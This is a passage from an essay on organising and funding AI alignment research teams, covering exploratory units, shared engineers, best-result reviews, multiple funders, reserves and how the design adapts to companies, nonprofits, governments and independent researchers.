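The example team could have eight researchers in three units, plus two engineers who work with all three. Two units would use methods with familiar odds of success, and the third, with three people, would run trials. No study supports these exact numbers.

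The main reason for the split is that the funder will probably want to see results in month 18. Suppose the units' results are independent and each unit has the same chance of success as the team in the worked example: 50% a year with a known method and 34% with a new idea. If all three units use known methods, there is a 12.5% chance that none succeeds in the first year. That chance rises to 16.5% if one unit explores a new idea and to 29% if all three do. One unit can therefore explore without greatly increasing the risk that the team will have nothing to show.

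Having only part of the team explore also reduces the loss during a trial. If three people in ten explore and everyone can use what they find, a trial can run for about 14 months and still be worthwhile, up from about 8. The 14-month figure is probably too high, because three people may need much longer than ten to learn the same thing, and a discovery in one area may not help colleagues who work on another.

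Holmström's argument about incentives is another reason to keep the two kinds of work apart. But if the split is permanent, people in the exploratory unit may end up with all the failures on their records while everyone else gets the papers. Letting people rotate after each trial would spread the career risk, though some time would be lost.

#### Small units with shared engineers

Resolution is trying a much larger version of this structure. A handful of research directors will have a lot of freedom over their area's research, hiring and culture, while the organisation provides things that small groups struggle to afford, such as engineering and security. Its founders hope to keep the focus and low coordination costs of small teams, but they worry that urgent work could lead everyone to pursue the same research direction, as they think has happened at AI companies.

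It is too early to know whether small units that share engineers work well. The broader evidence for small units is weak, since studies linking small teams to disruptive research judged team size by the number of names on a paper and used a disputed measure of disruption. The case for sharing engineers is mostly practical, because a two-person unit may badly need a specialist for three weeks but can't keep one busy all year.

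Shared engineers can become a bottleneck, however, because a unit with a deadline will usually get their attention before a unit with a speculative idea. The director could reserve a fixed amount of the engineers' time for trials, perhaps one day in four, and let the other units use whatever the trials didn't need.

### Reviewers who look at the best results

About three months before the renewal decision, the team should ask a few outside researchers to judge its two or three best results. Research outcomes are so skewed that an average or a paper count can mislead, as either would have for the Danish centre whose work led to a Nobel Prize. NIH's Pioneer evaluation suggests that experts can judge research usefully by reading papers, although the papers in that evaluation were already published and often years old.

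This evidence gives more support for looking at the best work than for trusting the reviewers. Reviewers can probably tell whether a result is sound, but not whether a new direction will matter. Alignment is also a small field, so a qualified reviewer may well be a competitor, a former colleague or a grantee of the same funder. Choosing one reviewer from a neighbouring field, such as computer security or statistics, would help a little.

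Judging only the best results also favours whoever made the most attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where each winning method was the best of roughly 150 and some of its apparent advantage was luck. Reviewers should therefore know how many trials the team ran and read the records of the ones it stopped, which would also help them see whether the exploratory unit had been working carefully.

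Such a review would cost $18,000 if three people each worked a 40-hour week at $150 an hour. That is 0.3% of what the team spends in its first 18 months. It may be harder to find three good people who are free for a week than to pay them.

### More than one funder

The NIH study is fairly strong evidence for having more than one source of money, because funding gaps had no detectable effect on employment in laboratories with several major grants. But those laboratories all got their renewals eventually, and their grants came from the same rich agency. An alignment team with two funders that both depend on AI share prices would have less protection.

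A second funder may also protect fewer people than it seems to. If it pays a quarter of the example team's costs, or $1 million a year, that money would cover only three salaries after the main funder left. This would still be worth having, because it would keep a small unit together long enough to finish its best project.

Each extra funder means more applications and reports, and project grants often can't pay for anything outside the agreed project. A ten-person team should probably start with one large flexible grant and look for a second in its first year, before it needs the money. The grants should end at different times, and ideally at least one funder's income should be unrelated to AI companies.

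### Adapting the design

#### A company team

A team inside an AI company needs a written commitment to a number of staff and a fixed amount of computing for a stated period. It can't rely on savings, because executives can take back any money it hasn't spent. A percentage is too easy to reinterpret, as the dispute over OpenAI's 20% promise showed. Staff should also know which other teams would take them if theirs closed.

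None of this binds executives very tightly. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after ten months, and Arb Research found no named successor in its 2025 review. The best protection may be for part of the team to do work that the company needs now. Lindsey's team helps investigate why models misbehave while continuing some basic research. Urgent requests could gradually take over the whole team's work, so the exploratory unit should have its own people and computing.

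Company researchers can often test an idea on the newest models within days, so they should be able to run shorter trials, and more of them, than anyone else.

#### A nonprofit

A nonprofit can use the design with few changes. Its board should adopt the reserve as a formal policy, so that the director can't spend it on hiring during a good month. The board should also decide in advance at what point it would close the organisation. Directors naturally want to wait for one more funder to reply, and waiting can use up the money for the staff's last six months of pay.

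#### A government unit

Government units often can't carry unspent money into the next financial year, so they may be unable to keep a cash reserve. They can instead offer staff longer employment contracts or the right to return to another post. Such contracts may protect staff better than a reserve, because they don't depend on any single program.

But secure jobs may not keep people, as the departures from Britain's AI Security Institute to Resolution showed. A government unit should therefore ensure that at least two people can run each program, and give researchers some freedom to start small trials without a full procurement process. The small exploratory grants that program officers at the US National Science Foundation could approve themselves are a reasonable model for this.

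#### An independent researcher

Someone on a six-month stipend who sets aside two months of living costs can count on only four months, which allows a trial of about seven weeks. With a one-year stipend and three months in reserve, the trial can last nearly four months. Doubling the stipend's length therefore more than doubles the length of the trial, even with a larger reserve.

Agents are very useful to independent researchers, who can't hire anyone. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* describes two smaller formalisation projects from 2026. One took 10 days and cost about $6,300 in model use, and the other took 35 days and cost about $15,000. Those sums are large for someone on a stipend, but a funder could easily add them to a grant.

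An independent researcher also has no colleagues to ask whether a project has stalled. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, publishes a review of each year and a plan for the next. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) links to his earlier reviews back to 2022, so readers can compare what he planned with what he did. A yearly review comes too late to stop a seven-week trial, so two independent researchers could agree to check each other's stop rules.

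### Terms that only the funder can grant

A team can write stop rules, invite reviewers and hire cautiously without asking anyone, but only its funder can lengthen the grant, pay in advance instead of in arrears, or let the team hold a reserve and move people between projects. The funder also controls whether the team is promised a renewal decision months before the money runs out. If the example team's funder decided in month 23 instead of month 18, the team would already have spent most of its reserve or started laying people off.

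The funder also determines the consequences of failure. Staff won't believe a director who says a failed trial is acceptable if the next grant depends on how many papers they publish. The funder could commit in the grant agreement to counting a well-documented failure in the team's favour at renewal, and to having reviewers look at the team's best results rather than the average.

Besides speeding up its decisions, Coefficient Giving encourages strong grantees to ask for more money for computing and salaries. Its announcement of these changes doesn't mention phase-down funding or how it will treat failed projects at renewal. Adding both would cost little compared with its recent grants.

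A funder can provide phase-down money more cheaply than teams can save it. If ten teams like the one in the example each keep $1.5 million in reserve, they tie up $15 million. Their funder could instead promise six months' salaries to any team it drops. If it expects to refuse two of the ten renewals, the promise has an expected cost of $3 million, which leaves $12 million for research.

However, a promise of phase-down money is useful only if the funder can still pay. In November 2022, such a promise from the FTX Future Fund would have been worthless. A team with six months' salaries in its own account could at least have kept paying people while it worked out whether it might have to return the money. A team with only one funder should therefore ask for the reserve in cash, even though this is more expensive to provide.
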